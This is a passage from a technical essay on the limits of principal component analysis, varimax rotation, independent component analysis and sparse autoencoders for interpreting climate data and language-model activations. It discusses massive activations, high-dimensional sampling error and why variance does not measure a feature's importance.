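North's rule accounts for only one neighbour at a time. This works well when there are far more observations than dimensions, but an activation may have thousands of dimensions and a study only a few hundred prompts. Suppose the number of dimensions, d, is 5,000, N is 400, and the data have variance 10 along one direction and variance 1 along every other. The angle formula gives an error of only 1° towards each of the other 4,999 directions. Because these directions are perpendicular, the total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. This comes to 1° × √4,999, or about 71°, which is far too large for the approximation to hold.

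Statisticians have an exact theory for this case, which they call the spiked covariance model. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, review what happens when d and N are both large and their ratio γ = d/N stays fixed. If the true leading eigenvalue λ is at most

1 + √γ,

the estimated first component is perpendicular to the true one in the limit, and so contains no information about it. Above this threshold, the angle θ between the two satisfies

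cos²θ = (1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1)).

*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) stresses that PCA can fail in this way even when the data are Gaussian. In the example, γ is 12.5 and the eigenvalue of 10 is well above the threshold of 4.5. But cos²θ is 0.846/2.389 = 0.354, so the error is still about 53°.

The estimated eigenvalue is also too large. In the limit, a true eigenvalue λ is estimated as λ(1 + γ/(λ − 1)), and noise alone would produce a largest eigenvalue of (1 + √γ)². The table gives both values for 5,000 dimensions and a true eigenvalue of 10.

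| Independent samples | Threshold | Largest eigenvalue from noise alone | Estimated first eigenvalue | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 76° |
| 400 | 4.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 53° |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 19° |
| 40,000 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 10.1 | 7° |

North's rule can miss this failure. With 400 samples, the first estimated eigenvalue is about 23.9 ± 1.7 and the second, which is noise, is about 20.6 ± 1.5. These ranges just fail to overlap, so the component would often pass, although it is 53° from the true direction. A fresh sample would expose the problem, because the variance along the estimated direction would average about 4.2 instead of 23.9. The large variance in the first sample came mostly from noise that happened to line up with that direction.

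The threshold is sharp only in the limit. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) explains that, for any particular d and N, the chance of losing the true direction rises gradually as the noise grows. The theory that Johnstone and Paul review also assumes independent observations, so N should again be the effective sample size.

How much this matters depends on the component. In the example, a direction with variance 10 has only 0.2% of the total variance. A direction with a quarter of the total would have an eigenvalue of about 1,700, and 400 samples would be enough to estimate it to within about 5°. The leading components of activations therefore often avoid this problem, but the tenth or fiftieth may not. Real activations also have unequal variances in their remaining directions, so a component may have others close to it in variance, in addition to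 the many small ones.

### Reproducible mixtures

A researcher can avoid most of these formulas by splitting the data into random halves and running PCA on each, as the University of Washington chapter suggests. With activations, all tokens from the same text should go in the same half. Otherwise, the halves will resemble each other even when the components would not recur in new texts.

A direction that passes such a test is reproducible, which is all North's rule was meant to assess. The University of Washington chapter warns that components may pass North's test but have no physical meaning.

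The French and formal features, which have equal strength and lie 53° apart, show that a precisely estimated component can still be far from both features. Their components have eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4, which are different enough to tell apart in any reasonable sample. If the features' strengths followed a normal distribution, 400 independent tokens would locate the first component to within about 2°. That component would still lie 27° from each feature, and more data would only make the estimate of this mixture more precise.

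## What large variance does and does not measure

More data can make the estimate of a component more precise, but it cannot show whether the component's variance reflects its importance to the model. That variance, the component's eigenvalue, depends on the units of the coordinates and on the prompts a researcher chooses. Even when both are fixed, training can give two equally useful features very different amounts of variance.

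### Centring, scaling and weighting

PCA adds up squared numbers, so its result changes when a variable's units change. The four points (5, 0), (3, 4), (−5, 0) and (−3, −4) have their first component along (2, 1), at 27° to the horizontal axis. Suppose both coordinates are in centimetres and we switch the second to millimetres. The covariance matrix then has rows (17, 60) and (60, 800), and the first component explains 98% of the variance instead of 80%. When we convert this component back to centimetres, it lies at 53° to the horizontal axis.

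Climatologists often avoid this problem by dividing each variable by its standard deviation, which amounts to running PCA on the correlation matrix. This cancels the units but changes the components again. With two variables, the correlation matrix has rows (1, r) and (r, 1), and its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1) for every r except zero. The covariance components exactly matched the switches of one of the two machines that could have produced the four points, but the correlation components, converted back to the original units, differ from the directions of those switches by 8° and 29°.

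Subtracting the average is also a choice. Without this step, PCA measures squared scores from the origin and uses C + μμᵀ instead of the covariance matrix C, where μ is the average. If the four points lay around (0, 10), the first component would point almost straight at their average.

| Treatment of the four points | Angle of the first component, in the original units | Share it explains |
|---|---|---|
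| Covariance matrix | 27° | 80% |
| Covariance matrix, second coordinate ten times larger | 53° | 98% |
| Correlation matrix | 34° | 76% |
| Points around (0, 10), average not subtracted | 86° | 87% of squared length |

Whether to use the covariance matrix or the correlation matrix depends on the data. The covariance matrix makes sense when all the variables share a unit and larger swings matter more. On a pressure map, it gives stormy regions the most weight. The correlation matrix gives calm and stormy regions equal weight, even if most of the variation in the calm regions is measurement error.

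Baldwin, Stephenson and Jolliffe, in *Spatial Weighting and Iterative Projection Methods for EOFs*, treat both as cases of a more general choice. They replace the sum of squares xᵀx with xᵀWx, where W is a matrix of weights, and the components then solve

CWe = λe.

Dividing by standard deviations is one choice of W. Another corrects for uneven spacing between grid points. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a regular grid has too many points there. Climatologists weight each point by the area it represents, because a pattern in the atmosphere should not depend on where the grid points are.

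The choice of weighting can change which pattern the leading EOF captures. Baldwin and colleagues applied three weightings to the same 528 months of Northern Hemisphere winds. When each kilometre of height counted about equally, the leading EOF captured the quasi-biennial oscillation, a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator. When each layer counted by its mass, which favours the dense air lower down, the leading EOF was mainly a north–south dipole. A weighting for angular momentum gave a pattern with both features. All three weightings are valid because each suits a different question about the winds.

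The model's behaviour doesn't determine how much weight PCA should give each direction. All the coordinates of an activation have the same unit, which seems to favour using the covariance matrix. Elhage and colleagues' point about rotation favours it too, because dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation would give the coordinate axes a special role. But stretching a direction and undoing the stretch in the next linear map also leaves the output unchanged. If a researcher rescales the data until every direction has variance 1, which is called whitening, PCA has nothing left to rank.

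### Choosing prompts is like choosing a region

Before he reviewed Buell's patterns in the literature, Richman had tested something similar with Peter Lamb on summer rainfall in the central United States. They ran PCA on three-day and seven-day totals for the whole region, then repeated it separately on parts of the region. The separate analyses gave the original patterns little support. Neither did the correlations between individual stations, although PCA had calculated the patterns from those same correlations. (Patterns that they had rotated with varimax did much better on both checks.)

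A set of prompts limits what PCA can find in the same way. Suppose a feature moves the activation by a distance s whenever it is active, and it is active on a fraction q of the tokens. Its variance is

s²q(1 − q).

Suppose the same model is run on three datasets, and its French and formal features have equal strength s and perpendicular directions. If half the tokens are French and 5% are formal, the variances are 0.25s² and 0.0475s², so the French direction ranks first with about five times the variance. If 5% are French and half are formal, the formal direction ranks first by the same factor. If all the text is in English, the French direction has no variance.

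Baldwin and colleagues point out that averaging a map over larger grid boxes can also change the EOFs and their ranking, because it removes small-scale variation. On one day's map of conditions near the surface, between 10% and 20% of the variance was at scales smaller than 10° of latitude and longitude. Averaging activations over a text similarly reduces the variance of features that change from token to token. Over 100 tokens, a feature that varies independently at each token keeps only a hundredth of its variance, while one that stays constant through the text keeps all of it. PCA on averaged activations will therefore favour topic, tone and language over grammar, however much the model relies on grammar.

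Sofroniew and colleagues averaged in this way to get one vector per emotion. They then subtracted the overall average, which removed anything that was the same in every story. This was sensible for a study of emotion, but it means that valence's 26% is a share of the differences between emotions. Valence's share of the variance in the model's activations as a whole could be far smaller.

### A first component that marks a few tokens

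When researchers run PCA on ordinary tokens without averaging, the first component often explains most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined ten language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 70B, and found that the first component explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Even a few such tokens can dominate the variance. If a fraction p of the tokens lies at a distance D from the rest, the gap between the two groups contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance. Suppose 1% of tokens are in the distant group, and D is 100 times the typical distance between a token and the average of its own group. The gap then contributes 99 times as much variance as everything else, so the first component, which points along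 the gap, explains about 99% of the total variance.

The concentration of variance in the first principal component comes from training. In Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers, Delisle and Tan found that this component explained 5% of the variance in the token embeddings and over 90% in layers four through eight. In three copies of the model with random weights, given the same texts, it explained about 4% to 5% at every layer.

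But the percentage also depends heavily on passage length. Delisle and Tan found that in the same Pythia model, the first component explained 88% of the variance with 128 tokens per passage, 67% with 512, and 33% with 2,049. We can predict most of this drop by assuming that each passage contains the same small number of massive tokens. The ratio of the first component's variance to the rest is about 7 at 128 tokens. Under that assumption, it should fall to a quarter of that at 512 tokens and a sixteenth at 2,049, which gives shares of 64% and 31%.

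In some models, nearly all of the effect comes from the first token of each text. The table gives the first component's share of the variance with and without those tokens, which make up little more than 1% of the data. It also gives the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token, after the researchers replaced the first component's score with either its overall average or its average at the same position in the text.

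| Model | Share, all tokens | Share, without first tokens | Loss, unchanged | Loss, overall average | Loss, average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 3% | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

The models depend on this direction to predict the next token. Removing it from Qwen raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 8% to 0.02%. Removing a random direction instead changed the loss by at most about 0.01 in these four models.

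Earlier work, which Delisle and Tan build on, links massive activations to attention sinks. An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens available to it. In many heads most of this goes to one token, often the first, which contributes almost nothing to the result, so the head can have almost no effect. Early layers write the massive activation that makes a token attract this attention. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction from what a single early layer wrote, the loss rose to 10.9 in Llama and 10.1 in Qwen. Restoring the original score at a middle layer did not undo the increase, which suggests that the layers in between depend on it. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma 2 models, removing the direction from either of the two early layers they tested made little difference, so the evidence about where these models write it is weaker.

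The massive activation marks the token that receives attention. How strongly other tokens attend to it depends on other parts of their activations. So even if the link is real, it is to be expected that, at tokens after the first, the score on the first component barely predicts how strongly a token attends to the first token.

This component therefore corresponds to a real mechanism, but it does not represent a concept in the text. In Pythia-1.4B, its score is almost exactly the length of the activation, with a correlation above 0.999. Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions from the activations of eight models. Using only the first component, average accuracy was 38% to 40%, not far above the roughly 35% expected from guessing. Using the whole activation, it was 79% to 86%, and removing the first component changed it by less than 0.2 percentage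 points. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing the true score with the average for its position worked just as well, so those models depend on a large value at the start of the text but hardly on how that value varies between texts.

Climatologists routinely remove variation of this kind. Baldwin and colleagues subtracted the average for each calendar month before calculating their EOFs, because the seasonal cycle would otherwise dominate the results. Similarly, subtracting the average activation at each position would remove most of the first component in GPT-2 and Llama. It would not be enough in Qwen, where other tokens also have massive activations.

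Image models allow a more direct check on where the variance comes from. In DINOv2, a transformer that processes images as small patches, the first component explained 96% of the variance among patches. Some versions of the model have extra tokens, called registers, which take over the role of the patches with massive activations. In those versions, the first component explained only 4% of the variance among ordinary patches.

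### A score of 99.96%

A dominant component also distorts any score based on total variance. Delisle and Tan showed this with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large trained dictionary. Their dictionaries for Qwen explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations but left unexplained 33% of the variance outside the first component.

To see how both can be true, let w be the first component's share of the variance. Let e₁ be the fraction of the variance along it that the dictionary misses, and e₂ the fraction it misses in all other directions. The two errors are perpendicular, so their squares add, and the fraction missed in total is

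e = we₁ + (1 − w)e₂.

The dictionary rebuilds the first component almost perfectly, so e₁ is close to zero and

e₂ ≈ e/(1 − w).

In Qwen, w is 0.99888, so 1/(1 − w) is about 890 and a total error of 0.037% becomes 33%. In GPT-2, the factor is 32, so a total error of 0.44% becomes 14%. A "dictionary" containing only the first component would already explain 99.89% of the variance in Qwen, so a score of 99.96% is much less impressive than it looks.

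Delisle and Tan also trained dictionaries for Qwen on partly whitened activations. These had 39% less error outside the first component than the ordinary dictionaries, but 2.4 times as much total error. Which dictionary is better depends on whether one cares about the content of the text or about total variance.

### Equally useful features with unequal variance

Conversely, a model can use a feature that has very little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built networks in which they knew what every feature was for. In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and was trained to compute two features through separate outputs: an easy one, whether one particular input was 1, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were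 statistically independent, and the trained network got both right on all the test examples.

The researchers then looked at the last layer before the outputs, where the network has already computed both answers and needs only a linear readout to produce each one. They predicted the activations from each answer in turn and measured how much of the variance it explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which returns to the experiment, reports that the easy answer explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%. A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, with the values of the hard answer scattered through both. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network only copied one input.

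To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the average activation when a feature was absent from the average when it was present, then added multiples of this difference to the activations. Adding the difference for one feature flipped every answer about that feature and none about the other, except that extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction also affected the easy answers. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller change to the activations than flipping the easy ones.

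Part of the gap in variance arises because the network learns the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature before adding the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to come from the many ways of computing a hard feature. A network can work out whether a sum is odd through different intermediate steps, which spread the feature's variance over several patterns. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

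Features present in only 10% of the examples also had less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The researchers attributed this to rarer features getting fewer training updates, but part of the difference follows from the formula s²q(1 − q). A feature present in 10% of examples has only 36% of the variance it would have at 50%, even if it moves the activation just as far. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier in a sequence, or that had more possible values, also tended to have more variance.

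Simple features do not always have more variance. Some image networks gave shape more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In the simple network, a common training method combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave the hard feature slightly more variance. Researchers therefore cannot apply a standard correction for simplicity, and there is no general rule for converting variance into importance.

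Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the problem extends well beyond PCA, because many methods in neuroscience treat variance as a proxy for importance. One such method compares two systems by checking which inputs each represents similarly. By this measure, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard one. They also discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in which a computer works on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the patterns in its memory reveal almost nothing about what it is computing.

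These networks are small and their tasks are artificial, so a tenfold gap may not be typical of language models. Lampinen and colleagues also mention work by Thomas Fel and colleagues, who found that simpler features tended to matter more to the decisions of a network trained on ordinary photographs. If that is common, large components will often be important. But the experiments show that a feature can be essential to half of what a network does and still not appear in the first two principal components.

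### Variance times squared gradient

A short calculation shows what is missing from an eigenvalue. Let y be an output of the model, such as its preference for one answer over another. Let g be the gradient of y, the vector that gives how fast y changes with each coordinate of the activation. For a small departure x from the average activation, y changes by about g·x. Writing x in terms of the principal components gives

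g·x = Σ (g·uₖ)(uₖ·x),

where uₖ is the k-th component and uₖ·x is its score. The scores are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of y simply add up:

var(y) ≈ Σ λₖ(g·uₖ)².

Each component's contribution to the variance of y is therefore its own variance, λ, times the squared gradient along it. PCA ranks components by λ alone, which gives the order of their contributions only if the gradient is similar along all of them.

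Suppose a layer has two principal components with variances 50 and 5, and the gradient of some output is 0.1 along the first and 1 along the second. Multiplying each variance by the squared gradient gives the component's contribution to the output's variance, which is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 for the first and 5 × 1 = 5 for the second. The first component therefore accounts for 91% of the variance in the activations but 9% of the variance in the output.

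The formula also fits the experiment with the easy and hard questions. When a feature has two equally common values a distance D apart, its variance is D²/4. The easy and hard features account for 50% and 5% of the variance, so the easy answers are about 3.2 times as far apart as the hard ones. If the network separates "yes" from "no" equally clearly at both outputs, the gradient of the hard output along its own direction must be about 3.2 times as steep, which makes the product of variance and squared gradient the same for both features. The steeper gradient agrees with the finding that a smaller push flips the hard answers.

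A component's importance depends on the output, because each output has its own gradient g. A researcher who cares about many outputs can average the matrix ggᵀ over outputs and prompts and use the result as W in Baldwin and colleagues' method. Squared length then measures how much a change in the activation alters the outputs. Averaging the gradients themselves instead could miss a feature that matters on every prompt. If an output depends on whether two features agree, the gradient along one of them changes sign with the other and can average to zero.

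The approximation works only for small changes, so it can mislead when activations are massive. Most transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. Making an already huge activation slightly longer therefore changes almost nothing, and the gradient along the first component is tiny at those tokens. But deleting the component is a large change, and in Qwen it ruined the model's predictions. The formula also assigns zero contribution to any direction along which the prompts' activations don't vary, although steering along it could still change the output a great deal.

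The same reasoning may explain an older warning about simplifying models with PCA. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues kept only the leading principal components of a transformer's keys and queries, the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which. According to Lampinen and colleagues, the simplified models could behave accurately on data like their training data but failed on harder test sets. An explanation based on the simplified model would therefore have left out something the original model used.

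A year later, Lampinen and colleagues suggested that the harder tests might depend on complex features with little variance. In their own network, keeping two components was enough for perfect answers to the easy question, but answers to the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Dropping the leading components instead damaged the easy feature more than the hard one. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard one moved to later and later components, so no fixed number of components would be sure to include it. They present this as only a possible explanation for the earlier failures, because their networks and tasks were different.

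The variances in the formula depend on the prompts, and the gradients depend mainly on the model. Suppose a component has a variance of 0.01 on the original data and a gradient of 1. It contributes 0.01 to the variance of the output, so removing it to simplify the model would have no noticeable effect on that data. If harder prompts raise its variance to 5, its contribution becomes 500 times larger, and the simplified model cannot reproduce it.

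## Rotated components, independent components and sparse dictionaries

Researchers who doubt that the directions of greatest variance mean much can keep the space those directions span and choose other directions inside it. Psychologists began doing this with test scores in the 1930s, and climatologists in the 1980s. Interpretability researchers go further when they train sparse autoencoders. All these methods look for directions that make the data simple to describe. This helps find mechanisms only if the model's own variables are simple in the same sense.

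### Turning two components by hand

Suppose a researcher keeps the first two components, u₁ and u₂, and drops the rest. For any angle θ, the directions

b₁ = u₁ cos θ + u₂ sin θ and b₂ = −u₁ sin θ + u₂ cos θ

span the same plane and together explain the same variance. PCA uses the angle that gives b₁ as much variance as possible. Rotation means choosing θ by some other rule.

The commonest rule is varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958. It favours patterns with a few large entries, or loadings, and many near zero. If there are p loadings in each pattern and bⱼₖ is loading j of pattern k, varimax maximises

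Σₖ [p Σⱼ bⱼₖ⁴ − (Σⱼ bⱼₖ²)²].

The bracketed term is proportional to the variance of the squared loadings in one pattern. It is zero when all the loadings have the same size and grows as a few of them become much larger than the rest.

We can test rotation on the strip of ocean with two overlapping sources of warmth. Its principal components are a basin-wide warming, (1, 2, 1), with variance 3, and a dipole, (1, 0, −1), with variance 1. If we scale each pattern so that its length is the standard deviation of its score, they become (0.71, 1.41, 0.71) and (0.71, 0, −0.71). Rotating these by 45° gives (1, 1, 0) and, after a change of sign, (0, 1, 1), which are exactly the patterns of the two sources.

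Whether varimax finds this angle depends on how we scale the loadings first.

| Scaling before rotation | Criterion at 0° | Criterion at 45° | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pattern has length 1 | 1 | 1 | Every angle ties |
| Each pattern's length is the standard deviation of its score | 5 | 4 | The original components |
| As above, then the loadings at each place rescaled to length 1 | 1 | 3 | The two sources |

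Kaiser recommended rescaling the loadings at each place, which gives the right answer here. But an ocean with a real basin-wide mode and a real dipole can have the same covariance matrix. Varimax on patterns uses only the loadings and variances, which come from the covariance matrix, so it must give the same answer for both oceans. In the second ocean, the principal components were already correct, and Kaiser's version of varimax would replace them with two regional patterns that do not exist.

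### Richman's case and Jolliffe's objections

Richman made the fullest case for rotation in 1986. He listed four faults of unrotated components: their shapes follow the shape of the region, they may change if the analysis covers only part of that region, sampling error mixes components with close eigenvalues, and they may represent the correlations in the data poorly. He also tested the methods on data with known flow patterns, and rotated components recovered those patterns better than unrotated ones.

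This is good evidence that rotation helps when the true patterns are localised. But on Dommenget and Latif's artificial data, built from three known modes, varimax recovered the local modes and missed the global one. A global mode has loadings of similar size everywhere, which the varimax criterion penalises. Rotation also doesn't entirely fix the first of the faults Richman identified, since Shea warns that rotated patterns may still depend on the domain.

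Jolliffe (1989), in *Rotation of Ill-Defined Principal Components*, accepted that rotation can be useful but thought climatologists and others applied it too widely. Rotation spreads the variance more evenly across components, so a researcher can miss a dominant one. The result also depends on the scaling, as in the ocean example, and on how many components the researcher keeps.

Hannachi and colleagues show how much the number kept can matter, using winter pressure over the Northern Hemisphere from 1948 to 2000. When they rotated three EOFs of length one, the North Atlantic Oscillation and a North Pacific pattern stood out. As they included more EOFs, these patterns gradually gave way to smaller ones. Scaling each EOF by the standard deviation of its score stopped this for the leading patterns, because the minor EOFs then carried little weight, but the later patterns still changed. (The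 first unrotated EOF was the Arctic Oscillation. Varimax would tend to break up a genuine hemispheric mode too, so its regional patterns do little to settle that debate.)

Rotation also has a drawback under any scaling. Hannachi and colleagues point out that it cannot keep both the patterns perpendicular and the scores uncorrelated. In the strip of ocean, turning the patterns of length one by 45° keeps them perpendicular, but their scores then have a correlation of 0.5. Turning the scaled patterns by the same angle keeps the scores uncorrelated but leaves the patterns 60° apart.

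Components with equal variances are the exception, so Jolliffe suggested a compromise in which researchers rotate only groups of components with nearly equal variances, whether or not they are the leading components. Within such a group, no component dominates, the scaling hardly matters, and the directions were not well determined by the data anyway. In one example, which used ratings of painters for composition, drawing, colour and expression, he left the first two components alone and rotated the last two, whose eigenvalues were 0.40 and 0.29. After rotation, one of the two was mainly a contrast between composition and expression. A different scaling moved the rotated patterns by only 6° and 2°.

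The advice suits activations well. A first component that marks massive activations should stay out of any rotation, because rotating it could spread the effect of a few extreme tokens over every direction. But the compromise cannot undo a mixture when the components' variances are well separated. In the strip of ocean, where the variances are 3 and 1, we would leave the components alone, which is correct for only one of the two oceans.

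A more basic objection to using varimax on directions in a residual stream is that the result depends on the choice of coordinates. This dependence makes sense in climatology, where each loading belongs to a place and we can reasonably expect some processes to be local. The coordinates of a residual stream have no such meaning, and varimax would return different directions for a rotated copy of the model that behaves identically. A simplicity criterion for activations should therefore apply to the scores and favor directions that are active on only a few tokens.

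### When the data choose the rotation

Statisticians long objected that the choice of rotation is subjective. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that if the underlying factors are Gaussian, every rotation fits the data equally well. For example, two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation.

Among independent variables, only Gaussian ones keep the same joint distribution under every rotation, a result that *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) traces to James Clerk Maxwell. If the causes are independent and not Gaussian, the data therefore contain information about the correct rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this information. It whitens the principal scores, giving each a variance of one, and then rotates them to make their distributions as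 far from Gaussian as possible.

One measure of that distance is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a score after scaling it to mean zero and variance one. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and a score that is usually near zero but occasionally very large has a much higher one. If two independent causes both have kurtosis κ, a mixture at angle θ has kurtosis

3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

Mixing always moves the value towards 3. At 45° it is halfway there.

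This can distinguish the two oceans, which the covariance matrix could not. If each source is inactive in 90% of months and warms or cools its region by a fixed amount in the rest, its kurtosis is 10. In the ocean with two overlapping sources, the principal scores are 45° mixtures with a kurtosis of 6.5, and rotating them by 45° raises it to 10. The principal scores already have a kurtosis of 10 in the ocean with a real dipole, so any rotation lowers it. *Independent component analysis of climate data* (Hannachi, Unkel and colleagues, 2009) accordingly presented ICA as a new look at EOF rotation.

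Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax, when applied to the scores, can also recover the factors up to their order and signs. This requires enough data and factors that are independent with kurtosis above 3. Any variable that equals zero more than five sixths of the time has kurtosis above 3, they prove, so sparsity, which psychologists had wanted because it made factors easier to read, also makes the rotation identifiable.

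Their main example is a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words in each. When they plotted pairs of principal scores, the articles formed streaks that ran out from the centre but did not line up with the axes. Varimax rotated the scores so that the streaks lay along the axes. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had recommended looking for such streaks in the 1940s, and wrote that points spread evenly inside a circle leave "one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Rohe and Zeng still had to use some judgement in choosing which components to rotate. They started with 50, discarded twelve that a few articles dominated, and rotated the first eight of the rest because there was a gap in the singular values after the eighth.

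The French and formal features, 53° apart and equally strong, illustrate these conditions. When each is active on 5% of tokens, its kurtosis is about 18, against 10.5 for the principal scores, and varimax on the scores finds both features. When each is active on half the tokens, its kurtosis is 1 and that of the principal scores is 2. Varimax favors high kurtosis, so it keeps the principal scores, which mix the two features. A method that accepts departures from the Gaussian value of 3 in either direction would find the features.

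ICA can also handle the two directions not being perpendicular, because it returns one direction for reading a feature and another for writing it. Reading along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to French, measures formality without picking up French. Adding formality requires pushing along (0.6, 0.8), which is 37° away from the reading direction. A principal component provides only a single direction for both.

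The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. If French and formality have a correlation of 0.5 in the chosen texts, their scores lie 60° apart after whitening, and no rotation of two perpendicular axes can match both. A researcher could prevent this by balancing the texts, but only after guessing what the features are. ICA can also fail when a variable needs a plane instead of a single direction. For 12 months evenly spaced on a circle, every direction in the plane has a kurtosis of 1.5, so kurtosis can't be used to pick one.

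*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sample size sufficient to recover the rotation. One term in it grows with 1/(κ − 3)², where κ is the factors' kurtosis, so factors whose kurtosis is ten times closer to the Gaussian value of 3 may need a hundred times as much data. With fewer observations than dimensions, searching for directions with high kurtosis is meaningless because even pure noise has them. With 400 prompts in 5,000 dimensions, for example, each prompt has a direction that separates it from all the others, and the kurtosis along that direction is about 400.

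### Independent components in language models

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per layer. Ordinary ICA software worked badly, partly because some tokens have extremely large activations. On raw activations, it converged in only two of GPT-2's 12 layers. Scaling every activation to length one raised this to eight, and requiring only 95% of the components to converge raised it to ten.

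In all three models, random directions had nearly Gaussian scores, while the ICA directions were far from Gaussian. This rules out a rotationally symmetric distribution, which every rotation would describe equally well. The million tokens came from 10,000 documents, so the effective sample size is much smaller than a million for features such as language, though it is probably still adequate for common features.

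Liu and Han then tried to label 150 randomly chosen components. They labelled 142 and were highly confident in 127 of those labels. They checked labels against matched prompts, which is much better than only reading the top examples. For example, a component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a sentence about when to fight a dragon in a video game, and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about when to leave before dinner. Over half of the labels concerned single words or short phrases.

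ICA's emphasis on words and phrases may partly reflect its criterion. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs before it responds, and found that components with higher kurtosis needed less, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A pattern tied to one rare word is inactive on almost all tokens, so its kurtosis is very high. A broad feature such as the language of a text may be active on half the tokens, which would make its kurtosis much lower. ICA will therefore show the rare-word pattern more clearly, even if the model relies on both.

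Other applications also found readable components. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) describes applying ICA to the pieces of images that a vision-language model processes. Some components responded to one kind of object across many pictures, and others to one part of the picture regardless of what was there. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports a component with Finnish translation vocabulary in a dataset of English–Finnish translations, but for some other datasets the top words formed no clear category.

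Liu and Han's components for the fixed token embeddings show that "readable" components can reflect both meaning and spelling. In Qwen, "king" and "queen" shared a component labelled "royal". "Queen" also scored highly on one for women and one for the letter Q, while "king" had one for the letter K but none for men among its top five. These are real regularities in how the model stores words, but the distribution of scores cannot show whether later layers use royalty and spelling as separate variables.

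### More directions than dimensions

ICA returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, but a model may use more features than that. Suppose three features lie in a plane, 120° apart. Exactly one is active on each token, and all three are active equally often and with equal strength. The variance is then the same in every direction, so PCA returns an arbitrary pair of axes. Neither PCA nor ICA can recover all three features, because each returns at most two directions in a plane. A dictionary of three directions can represent each activation with one nonzero coefficient.

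Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn dictionaries of this kind, often with tens of thousands of directions. An SAE computes a strength aᵢ for each direction fᵢ by taking a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. It then rebuilds the activation h as

h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …,

where b is a fixed vector. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. A newer version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation.

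Sparsity is a reasonable assumption about features of text, since most topics are absent from most sentences. But the sparsity penalty can also favor the wrong features. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for formal text, and the two often occur together. Describing formal French with the two true features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the dictionary has room for a third direction along (1, 1), that direction alone gives the same vector with a penalty of 1.41. Training will therefore tend to add an entry for "formal French", even if every later layer reads French and formality separately. Checking the entry's label and the reconstruction would not reveal the error, because the label would be accurate and the reconstruction perfect.

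If sparsity determined the dictionary, as non-Gaussian sources determine a rotation, repeated training runs should produce the same dictionary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by training SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. For dictionaries of about 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. SAEs trained with the standard penalty were more consistent between runs than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is useful for breaking up the activations but should not be taken for a complete list of the features the model uses.

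PCA always gives the same components for the same data, unless eigenvalues tie. The dictionaries were trained on the same data from the same model, so the differences between them must come from the dictionary training. A feature that appears in only one run may still respond to something real, but it is hard to defend the claim that it is one of the model's own units when another dictionary works without it.

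Gerasimov and colleagues reported in 2026 that subspaces are more stable across runs than individual features. Similarly, when two components have nearly equal eigenvalues, a sample determines the plane they span but not the axes within it. For example, one dictionary might cover the circle of months with twelve directions and another with eight at different angles. Few of the directions would match, but both sets would span the same plane.

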